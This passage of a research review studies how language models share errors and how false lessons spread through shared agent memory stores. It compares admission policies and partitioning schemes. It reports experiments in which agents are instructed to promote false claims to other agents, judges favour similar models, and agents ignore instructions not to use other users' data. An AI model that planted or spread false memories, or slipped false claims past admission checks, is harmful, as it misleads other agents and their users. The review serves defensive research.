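The 33 percent baseline assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option. If one wrong option is especially misleading, unrelated models will choose it too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this or for differences in question difficulty. Adjusting for difficulty mattered a lot in the analysis by Jo and colleagues.

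Models' errors on numerical estimates also depend on the question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Once a model's average error on a question was subtracted, its repeated answers to that question were almost independent. But the average errors of two different models correlated at about 0.65 across questions, by measures that limit the effect of outliers. Averaging more answers therefore reduces the random error but leaves the error that the models share.

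### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. On two sets of reasoning and exam questions, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

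Under this trend, better models can still fail together less often. If two models each have a 30 percent error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on 13.2 percent of questions. If their successors each have a 10 percent error rate and a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on only 5.5 percent. The newer pair is safer because each model makes fewer errors. But the second model is now also wrong on 55 percent of the questions the first gets wrong, up from 44 percent, so it catches a smaller share of the first model's errors.

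Similarity also affects how models judge other models. One Qwen model, judging without an answer key, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51 percent. Across nine judges, Goel and colleagues found that judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

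Data from 2026 confirm that current models share many errors, but they don't show whether similarity rises with capability. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average error correlation among 15 models of 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder exam. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 by the effective-number formula. These averages mix strong and weak models at one point in time, so they can't show a trend. It is also unclear from the results of Jo and colleagues how much of the earlier trend would remain after a full adjustment for difficulty.

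### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen's larger experiment tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its main result comes from MATH-500, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice options. All 67 models answered 330 of the problems, and all 67 were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 3.0 to 8.1 percent). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53.

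An operator can't calculate the all-wrong rate from that correlation. Chen gives a small example with three models, each wrong half the time, in which any two are both wrong a quarter of the time. Every pair looks perfectly independent. Yet these figures fit two different patterns:

- On a quarter of questions nobody is wrong, and on the rest exactly two models are. All three are never wrong together.
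- On three-quarters of questions exactly one model is wrong, and on the rest all three are. The all-wrong rate is 25 percent.

The Eckhardt-Lee model also shows that data on pairs can't establish how often larger groups fail together. The chance that n versions all fail is E[θⁿ], where θ is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given problem, but data on pairs give only E[θ²]. Ten models will rarely all fail on a problem that half of models get wrong, but a problem that every model gets wrong adds as much to the chance of joint failure for ten models as for two.

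Chen estimated the size of this effect by fitting a standard statistical model to the data on pairs. It assumes that each model's success depends on one factor shared by all the models and on chance. It predicted that all the models would be wrong together 2.1 percent of the time, but the true rate was about 2.5 times as high. Allowing every pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3 percent. The prediction was accurate for two models but fell further short as more were added, reaching the 2.5-fold gap at 67.

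The statistical model should use the correlation between underlying tendencies to fail, which was 0.78, rather than the correlation between right-or-wrong results, which was 0.53. Chen mistakenly used 0.53 in an earlier version of the analysis, which made the rate at which all the models were wrong look 32 times as high as predicted.

### Limits on voting and routing

The all-wrong rate sets a ceiling on the accuracy of any system that returns one of its models' answers, such as a majority vote or a router, which sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. On MATH-500 the ceiling is 94.8 percent. The best single model scored 83.6 percent, so perfect routing could add at most 11.2 points. The ceiling doesn't apply to agents that can run tests and try again, since they may find an answer that no model gave at first.

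In practice, combining models achieved far less than it could have. On the easier benchmarks, a perfect router among 15 models would have scored 4.4 points higher than the best single model. A trained router achieved about 9 percent of that gain, too little to distinguish from zero, and a language model acting as the router sent every question to the same top model. Voting often lowered accuracy. Averaged over all 455 possible trios, a majority vote scored 10 points below the trio's best member on the harder exam and 2 points below on the easier questions.

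Using different models helped when they were about equally good. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best of those models. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average.

The format of a question strongly affects how often every model gets it wrong. Of 130 graduate-level science questions with four options, none was missed by all 52 models tested. But if 52 models guessed independently, the chance that all would miss a given question is about 3 in 10 million, so a rate near zero is little evidence of what the models know. When Chen removed the options and gave 79 of the questions to 18 models, all 18 models failed on 10 questions, or 12.7 percent. Fleet agents usually have no list of options to choose from, so multiple-choice results probably understate how often every model in a fleet would fail.

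### How wrong answer keys distort the figures

If an answer key is wrong, the grader marks correct answers as wrong, so models that solved the problem appear to share a failure. Each wrong key on MATH-500 would add 0.3 points to the all-wrong rate, and five would account for nearly a third of it.

Wrong answer keys can't explain all of the shared failures. From a set of programming problems, Chen kept only the 63 whose published solution passed the grader, and all 18 models still failed five of them (7.9 percent). The result for the science questions without options is less certain, because five language models judged the answers. The 12.7 percent figure counts an answer as correct if a majority of the judges accept it. The figure falls to 3.8 percent if one judge's acceptance is enough and rises to 24.1 percent if all five must accept the answer.

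Wrong answer keys can also make models' mistakes look more alike as the models become more accurate. Suppose 2 percent of keys are wrong, the grader marks both models wrong on all of those questions, and the models otherwise fail independently. Bad keys then cause about a third of the joint errors if each model's true error rate is 20 percent, and almost nine-tenths if it is 5 percent. Researchers who find rising similarity among very accurate models should therefore check the answer keys for the questions that all the models miss.

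### Changing the model and changing the vendor

Unlike leaderboard comparisons, the experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) changed which model an agent used and measured the effect. In 18,000 trials, one agent handed work to another, and both were scored by fixed rules. When the two agents ran on the same small Mistral model, their failures correlated at 0.92. In 90 percent of the trials where at least one agent failed, both did.

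Giving one agent a different model weakened the association in all six comparisons, across three arrangements of agents. Choosing the new model from another vendor had no consistent further effect, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted one before the experiment. As a check, they kept one same-model pair unchanged in every condition, and its results did not differ in any of 15 comparisons.

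The 0.92 figure may partly reflect the handoff, since an agent can fail because it received bad work. The drop after changing the model is better evidence that the shared model matters.

Correlations are also hard to compare when agents fail at different rates. If one agent fails on 10 percent of tasks and another on 5 percent, their correlation can't exceed 0.69, even if the second fails only where the first does. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that this limit can reverse the apparent order of two arrangements, so they also report odds ratios, which don't have this problem.

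Whether correlated failure does harm depends on the second agent's role. Suppose two agents each fail on 10 percent of tasks. If both must succeed, 19 percent of tasks fail when the agents' failures are independent, but only 10 percent when they are fully shared. If the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, it misses mistakes on 1 percent of tasks when failures are independent and on 10 percent when they are fully shared.

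Other studies agree that a change of developer or model family has only a modest effect:

| Study and measure | Same developer or family | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, error correlation, easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, error correlation, harder exam | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, both accept a false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |

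Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true. The figures in the table come from simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With another type of classifier, the correlation was again lower for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family, but both models accepted a false claim slightly more often, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so an operator would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking that its models come from different families.

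Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, offers a reason why changing vendors has only a weak effect on shared mistakes. A different vendor changes the training procedure and some of the model's lineage, but vendors usually train on overlapping public data, and an operator may give every model the same tools and retrieved documents. Ghanem also proposes testing a reviewing agent by dividing the rate at which it misses flaws made by the agent it reviews by the rate at which it misses flaws from an independent source. If it misses 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the two agents share blind spots.

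### Estimating shared failure from ordinary output

Testing a pair normally requires questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from the way models write. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a compression program. For two responses x and y, the distance is

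(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the length after compression and xy is one response followed by the other. If the responses share patterns, the program can reuse them and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters and removed whatever distance the shuffled text would predict, which left differences in order and structure.

Pairs with a larger remaining distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, too weak to predict reliably how any one pair will behave. Similarity of meaning did not help predict shared wrong answers once the analysis included the structural measure.

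The measure was more useful for choosing groups. Under a majority vote, groups of five models that scored high on it gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy. They also gave slightly more correct answers. When Tieman and Markou required four of the five models to agree, the diverse groups declined to answer more often but were no more accurate when they did answer.

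Gorbett and colleagues describe another check that needs no answer key. An operator asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. Counting these cases gives a guaranteed minimum number of shared errors, but it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

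### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate at 90.5 percent, while a majority vote of all 15 models reached 84.3 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so the vote missed an answer that at least one model had right on about 14 percent of them.

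Manrique and colleagues attribute the result to shared mistakes and report that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The published scores support this explanation. The 15 models average 74.6 percent, and a majority vote among models of that accuracy would be right about 98 percent of the time if they failed independently. The actual vote achieved about 0.4 of the possible gain over an average model, close to the redundancy effectiveness that Nogueira and colleagues found for code.

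Many operators do not know which model is best, and the vote would help them because it beat 11 of the 15 models. Once an operator has test results like these, using Gemini alone is cheaper and more accurate. Manrique and colleagues conclude that any further gain must come from better models or authoritative sources, not consensus. However, their evidence comes from an equal vote of all 15 models, which counted the weakest, at 57.7 percent, as heavily as the strongest. A smaller panel of strong models, or a vote weighted by past accuracy, might do better.

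Only five questions were missed by all 15 models. For three of them, the answer key was probably not a fair standard, because one question depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine. The models probably missed the other two because the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none of the above", which they tended to avoid. Leaving out the first three would cut the share of questions that every model missed from 1.6 to 0.7 percent. Another question, which 14 models missed, had a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)".

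### Models that also share lessons

None of the leaderboard studies can establish what causes two models to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The pipeline experiment does provide causal evidence about the effect of changing the model, but it tested a handoff within a task, which is different from a store that agents keep reading and adding to across many tasks.

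Shared lessons could raise or lower the rate at which models fail together. Suppose two models from different developers each fail on 5 percent of cases and both fail on 1 percent. If both read and follow a false lesson that covers another 4 percent of cases, their joint failure rate rises to about 5 percent. If they instead read a sound lesson that resolves half of their joint failures, the rate falls to 0.5 percent. The correlation between the models' failures before they shared lessons would not predict either change.

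## Experiments on false lessons in a shared store

A false lesson misleads a fleet only if the store accepts it and agents then follow it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured acceptance and use separately in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. They ran teams of agents on a shared store and logged everything the agents wrote to it or read from it.

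### Six agents, six rounds and one store

Each team has six agents and works for six rounds. An agent receives source documents from time to time and can see the claims already in the store. It proposes one-sentence claims, citing the documents and stored claims that support them. An admission policy then determines whether to store each claim, keep it private, request more evidence or abstain. Every agent can read a stored claim from the next round on. At the end, a separate reader that sees only the store answers a question in at most ten words.

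Li and colleagues invented all the facts, so they know which claims are true and which documents are copies. In one scenario, two agents receive web pages that name different people as the new head of a county board, and two rounds later another agent receives a register document confirming one of the names. In others, one agent receives a document and a copy of it, either verbatim or reworded.

They ran 100 set-ups on each of four model families, represented by Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. They compared eight policies. Two are extremes that store everything or nothing. The others work as follows:

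- Majority vote stores a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing in view contradicts it.
- The independence vote requires two supporting sources after merging near-duplicates. Two more policies that discount copied sources made almost the same decisions.
- A model acting as judge reads the claim, its sources and the store, and then decides.
- The source-type rule stores a claim if a recent, authoritative document supports it and nothing contradicts it.

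### What readers do with a stored falsehood

When the store held one false claim and no true one, the reader repeated the false claim in 97 to 99 percent of cases in every model family, across 553 cases. Li and colleagues told the reader to use only the store, which they said contained vetted beliefs, and no model could have known the invented facts, so the result doesn't show that the models are unusually prone to repeating falsehoods. But a reader of this kind provides no second check on what the store accepts.

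False memories are less likely to mislead a model on subjects it handles well. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026), false information in memory changed only 82 of 1,064 answers to multiple-choice questions on computing topics. GPT-5.4-Mini almost never changed its answer, while Phi3-14b changed about a third of its answers on cybersecurity. But an agent can identify the right answer and still follow a false memory. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a weekly total. When a question asked only for the total, the agent identified 61 as the answer but still gave 122.

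The lessons a fleet shares are often more like the invented facts than the exam questions, because they are about one company's customers, systems or code, which the model may never have seen in training.

A true claim in the store gives considerable protection against a false one. With one of each present, the reader gave only the false answer in 15 percent of 160 cases and gave both answers in another 29 percent. Here the model families did differ, with Qwen mentioning the false answer in 60 percent of cases and Claude in 16 percent. With three or more false claims against one true one, the reader gave only the false answer in 42 percent of only 24 cases. All the evidence for this protection comes from scenarios in which an official document later confirmed the truth.

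In longer tasks, agents may fail to act on such contrary evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs that agents rescued by noticing such evidence, so it overstates how often agents ignore it.

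### How repetition passes for evidence

Suppose one agent stores the refund lesson. A second agent retrieves it, rewords it and writes it back, and a third does the same. The store now holds three versions from three agents, so counting agents or wordings gives three pieces of support. But all three versions come from one observation, so they are a single fault domain in He and Yu's terms.

Citations don't reliably show when an agent has copied a stored claim. Li and colleagues told agents to declare any stored claim they relied on, but most of the about seven false claims that Llama agents proposed per run were restatements that cited nothing.

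Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, examined the problem in real agent records. People judged whether 120 candidate lessons, taken from 79 recorded runs and some project reports, were safe to store without review. Qi and colleagues then compared several rules with those judgements:

| Rule | Lessons stored automatically | Unsafe lessons among them | Share of safe lessons stored | Share sent to a person |
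|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 120 | 53 | 100% | 0% |
| Count distinct sources | 110 | 44 | 99% | 0% |
| Discount sources that depend on each other | 31 | 1 | 45% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 97% | 38% |

Counting distinct sources hardly helped. Discounting dependent sources removed nearly all the unsafe lessons, but it left people to review more than two-thirds of the candidates. A simpler rule, which sends a lesson to a person whenever its support is not clearly independent, was about as safe. It stored 88 percent of the safe lessons automatically and sent 49 percent of candidates for review. These are small samples from one project. On the 35 candidates that Qi and colleagues set aside for testing, 11 percent of the lessons stored by the dependency rule were unsafe (uncertainty range 0 to 38 percent).

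Qi and colleagues also collected 133 candidate lessons from public runs of coding agents, and reviewers judged none of them safe to store automatically. Eleven had passed an automatic check but turned out to be boilerplate, file dumps, side effects of shared tools or debugging notes of no further use. The result suggests that an automatic extractor can fill a store with material that isn't a lesson. It doesn't mean that ordinary lessons are all unsafe, because the researchers had selected candidates with a high potential impact and set a strict standard.

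Repeating a false claim may do less to spread it than to get it past a rule that counts support. Li and colleagues reran part of their experiment with agents that could write to the store but not read it. Claude teams proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, yet the number of false claims stored fell only from 28 to 27. The false claims had come from the source documents, and the store accepted everything in this test, so extra agreement could make little difference. Li and colleagues did not test whether repetition helps false claims past the stricter policies.

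A larger experiment gave a similar result. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a simulated web that all of them could search and add articles to. One agent had instructions to promote a false claim, such as the existence of a seventh member of a pop group. With Qwen3-8B agents, the final acceptance rate among the other five was 84.4 percent if believers could publish supporting articles and 83.1 percent if they could not. In a separate test without discussion, one false article among ten search results led to 88 percent acceptance, and five led to at least 98 percent.

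### What each admission policy costs

The table gives Li and colleagues' results in percent, as ranges across the four model families. Exposure is the number of times a reader consulted the store while it held a false claim, relative to the number for a store with no filter. Correct answers are a share of the set-ups that included a true answer.

| Policy | False proposals stored | True proposals stored | Exposure | False answers | Correct answers |
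|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 32–47 | 65–77 |
| Majority vote | 11–100 | 10–96 | 86–100 | 34–45 | 62–77 |
| Model as judge | 32–100 | 32–100 | 47–100 | 19–45 | 40–78 |
| Independence vote | 12–31 | 5–13 | 24–29 | 11–18 | 17 |
| Source-type rule | 12–16 | 13–48 | 11–15 | 6–9 | 58–65 |

Majority vote gave little protection. With Llama, it stored only 11 percent of false proposals, but exposure stayed at 98 percent of the unfiltered level because the agents kept proposing the same falsehoods, and one accepted copy is enough to reach every reader. An operator who tracks the share of bad lessons rejected could therefore see a high rejection rate even when the store is unsafe.

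The judge's value depended on the model. Qwen accepted every proposal, while Claude roughly halved exposure but stored fewer than half of the true proposals.

The independence vote rejected true claims more often than false ones. In the 60 main set-ups for each family, it stored no claims, true or false. All its correct answers came from ten set-ups in which one agent received two independent sources together. Li and colleagues applied the vote to the sources cited for each proposal separately, so corroboration that reached a different agent probably did not count. A version that pooled evidence across agents might reject fewer true claims.

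The source-type rule had the lowest exposure in every family, but it reduced correct answers by between 2 and 19 percentage points compared with no filter. It also relies on documents being labelled correctly. All the false claims it stored came from ten set-ups per family in which a reworded copy of a falsehood carried the label of a register document, and readers gave the false answer in 70 percent of those runs. The overall rate of 6 to 9 percent therefore depends on how many mislabelled documents Li and colleagues included. The rule also produced no correct answers in one group of scenarios, which apparently lacked an authoritative source.

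Lessons that agents learn from their own work usually have no official document to support them, so a strict source-type rule would keep out most of the useful ones along with the refund lesson. An operator would have to decide what else counts as authoritative, such as a passed test or a person's approval.

Better detection of copying would not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues gave one version of the independence vote perfect knowledge of which documents were copies. They then compared how often a false claim and a true claim entered the store, depending on the second source:

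| Policy | Word-for-word copy (false / true) | Reworded copy (false / true) | Independent source (false / true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% / 90% | 90% / 95% | 95% / 97% |
| Independence vote | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Independence vote with perfect knowledge of copying | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |
| Source-type rule | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |

Each figure comes from 20 to 40 runs, so small differences mean little. Even with perfect knowledge of which sources were independent, the vote rejected copies whether they were true or false, and it accepted a falsehood whenever two unrelated sources supported it. Knowing which sources are independent helps in judging how much evidence there is, but independent sources can still be wrong.

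Two existing memory tools did no better. Mem0, which merges duplicate entries, rejected none of the false proposals when used on its own. A-MemGuard, which checks a proposal for consistency with its sources and nearby entries, rejected 0 to 18 percent, because most false proposals agreed with the documents they cited.

Better policies are possible. On 400 prepared cases, simple statistical classifiers trained on examples chose the benchmark's correct action about 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the best fixed rule. The classifiers need the complete evidence for each case, which a running store may not have.

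### How a wrong rule survives its own deletion

No policy in the benchmark removed claims, so none of the 1,695 false claims that entered the stores was corrected. Deleting them might not have been enough, because agents can relearn a deleted rule from records of tasks in which they followed it.

Wang and colleagues, who call this error reproduction, express the chance that a newly extracted rule continues the error as the product of three probabilities:

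q × α × η.

Here q is the chance that an extraction uses a record made under a bad rule, α is the chance that it then produces another bad rule, and η is the chance that the store accepts the result. If these are 30, 20 and 50 percent, 3 percent of extractions add another bad rule this way. To bring q to zero, the operator must both delete the original rule and exclude the records made under it, which requires a log of the rules in use during each task.

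The evidence that false lessons lead to more false lessons in practice is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as bad if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of six settings, rules extracted from records made under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But a rule needed only three retrievals to qualify, and a sound rule that agents retrieve mainly for hard tasks would look bad by this measure.

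Their benchmark results are stronger evidence that stored rules can do harm, whatever the mechanism. They tested three models on text versions of household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new tasks. Average success was 41 percent without memory, 49 percent with stored rules, 49 percent with rules and task records, and 54 percent with records alone. The best design averaged 60 percent. It kept the records, wrote guidance for each task when useful, and discarded the guidance afterwards.

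Agents sometimes did worse with memory than without it. On the household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 7 percent of the time with ExpeL, a system that extracts general rules from past attempts, and 29 percent of the time without memory. On the science tasks, the same model scored 7 percent with both rules and records and 9 percent without memory, a difference of only about one task in 60. Memory that held only rules beat no memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, so stored rules are not harmful in general.

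The most direct test changed only whether the agent kept its guidance for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four comparisons, by 28 and 12 points for Llama and by 3 and 7 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next. In a separate test on 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 40 percent with correct skills, 23 percent with no skills and 20 percent with deliberately wrong skills, a difference of only one task between the last two.

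Wang and colleagues studied only single agents that learned from their own work. In a fleet, every agent that followed a wrong rule would add records to the pool from which new rules come, which could make the rule more likely to return. But agents that had never read the rule would add records that contradict it. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on repairing entries derived from a bad one as sparse.

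Yu and colleagues tested correction in groups. After five rounds, they silenced the agent promoting the false claim but left its articles on the web, and acceptance among the other agents changed by less than one percentage point. Adding articles that refuted the claim then reduced acceptance from 84 to 57 percent, while sending a correction directly to every agent reduced it to 28 percent. For a fleet, this suggests sending corrections to the agents as well as filing them in the store.

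### Teams that mix model families

No model family tested in the admission benchmark was immune to a false belief in the store. The same model served as all six agents and the reader, so the study does not show how a mixed team would behave.

One comparison included a judge from a second model family. When Qwen judged proposals from Qwen agents in the 60 main set-ups, it stored 33 false and 45 true claims. When Claude Opus 5 judged proposals from Qwen agents, it stored 17 false and 34 true claims. Claude is also a much stronger model, which alone may explain the improvement.

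Yu and colleagues came closer to a mixed team sharing one store. They had Qwen3-8B promote 100 false claims to agents running other models. The table compares the results with their main experiment, in which one model played every part:

| Model of the five other agents | Accepted the claim, promoter runs the same model | Accepted the claim, promoter runs Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 10% |
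| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 73% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 81% |

A false claim written by a model from one family can mislead models from others. Acceptance fell for the first three models and rose for both Llama models, so a difference in family did not consistently protect readers. These changes may reflect differences in how persuasively the models write, since the promoter in the first column was often far more capable than Qwen3-8B. The five readers in each test also appear to have run on the same model, so none of them could supply the dissent that a mixed fleet might produce.

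Other researchers have shared memory between model families to improve performance. *MemRL* (2026) reports that a memory built by Gemini-3-pro raised GPT-5.2's score on a hard exam from 35 to 57 percent and Qwen3-235B's from 15 to 53 percent. If useful lessons carry over this well, wrong ones may too. In *EpiCon* (2026), one agent system built a memory and another extended it, and the benefits varied by task.

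Mixing model families could also improve the lessons. *MemCollab* (2026) compares different models' attempts at the same task and tries to keep guidance that holds for all of them, leaving out habits peculiar to one model. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), some agents performed worse after 30 hours in a simulated world than agents with no experience, and the researchers suspect false beliefs in their notes. One agent had recorded that it must throw towers into place rather than set them down. The errors differed from agent to agent, so the researchers suggest that sharing notes could help correct them.

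That should work if agents form their beliefs separately and then compare them. If they all read one store from the start, a false belief may spread before any agent has recorded a different one. None of these studies planted a false lesson in a store that several model families read from and wrote to, so they can't show which effect would be larger in a mixed fleet.

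## Experiments on splitting lesson stores by tenant, task or model family

An operator can divide a lesson store by tenant (one customer or organisation), by task or job role, or by the model family that writes and reads the lessons. Each division blocks a different route by which one false lesson can reach many agents:

| Division | What it contains | What can still affect every partition |
|---|---|---|
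| Tenant | Lessons drawn from one customer's cases | Flaws in the model or harness, and lessons that a vendor supplies to all customers |
| Task or role | Lessons that suit only one kind of work | Flaws in the model, and misleading feedback that all roles receive |
| Model family | Mistakes that one family is prone to write down | Wrong documents, tools and ratings that every family relies on |

Dividing the store by tenant would keep one company's refund lesson from other companies, but every service agent in that company could still read it. Dividing by role would keep it from agents that write reports or fix software, which have little use for it. Dividing by model family would help only if the other families had not learned the same lesson from the same customer ratings. Every division also leaves agents with fewer lessons, and most of the experiments measure only this drawback.

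### Filters between tenants and fleets

A single database can be partitioned by filtering search results. In the design of Margalit and colleagues, one service stores all memories and labels each with its tenant, fleet and author. When an agent searches, the service finds the items closest in meaning to the query and then drops any that the agent isn't allowed to see. The partition holds only while this filter works on every route to the data.

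On 30 May 2026, they tested the filter in their own commercial service, MemClaw. They set up four fleets of six agents within one tenant. One agent in each fleet stored two items, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then searched for all eight items, which made 192 probes. The service should have returned the item in 28 probes and withheld it in the other 164. It wrongly returned the item in 72 of the 164, or 44 percent, and failed to find it in 4 of the 28.

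An agent could also fetch another fleet's item by identifier, even when its trust level should have prevented this, because the service identified the agent but then checked only the tenant. The company fixed this the next day, and 36 further attempts all failed. The reported fix concerned fetching by identifier, not searching.

Every probe stayed inside one tenant, so the 44 percent does not measure leakage between customers. Margalit and colleagues expect the service to reject requests from other tenants but did not test this. The figure is also not a general rate for the service, because each query repeated the text of the item it sought, which makes retrieval more likely than an ordinary query would, and because a separate test found no leaks in 80 searches by agents from other fleets. Still, an operator who relies on a filter to contain false lessons should test it with searches that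 ought to fail.

The same study found an obstacle to correcting lessons. When the service accepted two contradictory facts, the newer one replaced the older in all 90 cases. But a check for duplicates runs first, and it rejected 206 of 400 writes. A correction can look like a duplicate because it often resembles the statement it corrects. For example, "offer a refund early" and "never offer a refund early" differ by one word. Some of the rejections came from repetitive test sentences, so the size of the problem is unclear. In a divided store, the operator has to get each correction past this check in every partition that holds the false lesson.

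### What users lose when their agents learn alone

ShareMem, Hu and colleagues' system for sharing lessons between users, is a compromise between a single shared store and separate stores for each user. Each user's agent condenses its experience into local lessons and passes any changes to a common pool, where a second step merges them with contributions from other users' agents. Personal preferences stay in each user's own memory. A shared lesson describes how to do a task and which preferences to look up, and the receiving user's memory supplies the values.

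The benefit of sharing depended on how many relevant lessons each agent already had. On web-navigation tasks, sharing raised the rate of correct steps by 4.1 percentage points when agents had no lessons of their own from the website. The gain was 1.3 points when they had such lessons for about half their tasks, and it disappeared when they had them for nearly all. A large customer with plenty of relevant experience may therefore lose little by keeping its lessons separate, but a new or small one could lose more.

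The advantage of shared over separate memory also depended on the quality of the evidence. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with records of agents' own attempts, including failed ones, the advantage shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. Fleets that learn from their own work are closer to the condition with agents' own attempts, so results based on human demonstrations probably overstate what these fleets would lose by splitting their memory.

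Strict screening of lessons does more harm when a store is divided. In another test, agents began with no lessons, and the system learned only from attempts that met a minimum success rate. Raising that minimum from 50 percent to nearly 100 percent cut the number of websites covered from 57 to 7 with separate stores and from 58 to 15 with a shared pool. Performance dropped by 2.6 points with separate stores and by 0.2 with the pool. The source-type rule that did well in the admission benchmark of Li and colleagues is also strict, so an operator who combines it with small partitions may be left with very few lessons.

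Condensing the shared pool improved average performance but could concentrate risk. In three runs of a coding benchmark with 20 users each, the condensed pools ended with 40, 17 and 1 lessons. When the system only added lessons, the pools grew to between 462 and 493 lessons, and scores were lower in all three runs. Every user of the one-lesson pool received the same shared advice. If that lesson had been false, the pool would have had no other lesson to contradict it, although each agent also had its own local lessons.

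Hu and colleagues also tried pooling the preferences. They labelled each one with its owner and instructed agents not to apply other people's preferences, but some agents applied them anyway. A language model repeatedly checked the failed tasks in which an agent had seen other users' preferences, and attributed about 3.4 percent of those failures to this mistake on each of two benchmarks. For Gemma on the coding benchmark, the figure was 10.7 percent. Labelling other users' preferences and instructing agents to ignore them is therefore a weaker barrier than not retrieving them.

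### Splitting by task or role

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, tested moving lessons between job roles. Their benchmark has 382 workplace tasks from six roles in technology companies. The lessons are skills, which are written procedures for a kind of work, such as handling PDF files. A PDF skill that a model revised using project managers' tasks raised scores on those tasks by 11.7 points, and one revised using data scientists' tasks raised scores on those tasks by 6.2 points. Exchanging the two skills lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

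The proposed explanation is that project managers want a PDF summarized for executives, while data scientists want its data extracted. This is a good reason to keep detailed procedures with the role that produced them, but the figures cover only one skill and two roles, so they do not show how large the loss usually is.

Partitions can also be too narrow. Belikova and colleagues had five systems revise skills using either one task or five. On new tasks, skills revised from one task scored 0.2 points lower on average than the originals, while those revised from five scored 4.9 points higher. Without one system, Hermes, the average gain from five tasks is 1.6 points. Another system, EvoSkill, gained 14.9 points on the single task it had learned from and lost 2.7 on new ones. An agent that learns from very few cases may write lessons that don't hold for other tasks, even within its own role.

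Unlike exchanging PDF skills, sharing lessons across different kinds of coding work improved results. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used six benchmarks, ranging from short contest problems to repairs of large projects and machine-learning research. For each benchmark, agents could read only lessons from the other five. Average success rose by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, 2.6 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 for a Qwen coding model.

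On three of the benchmarks, they also compared these outside lessons with those of a system that learned only from the same kind of task. The success rate was 63.0 percent with the outside lessons and 60.1 percent with the same-task lessons. This doesn't establish that outside lessons are better, because there were 431 of them and only 97 same-task lessons.

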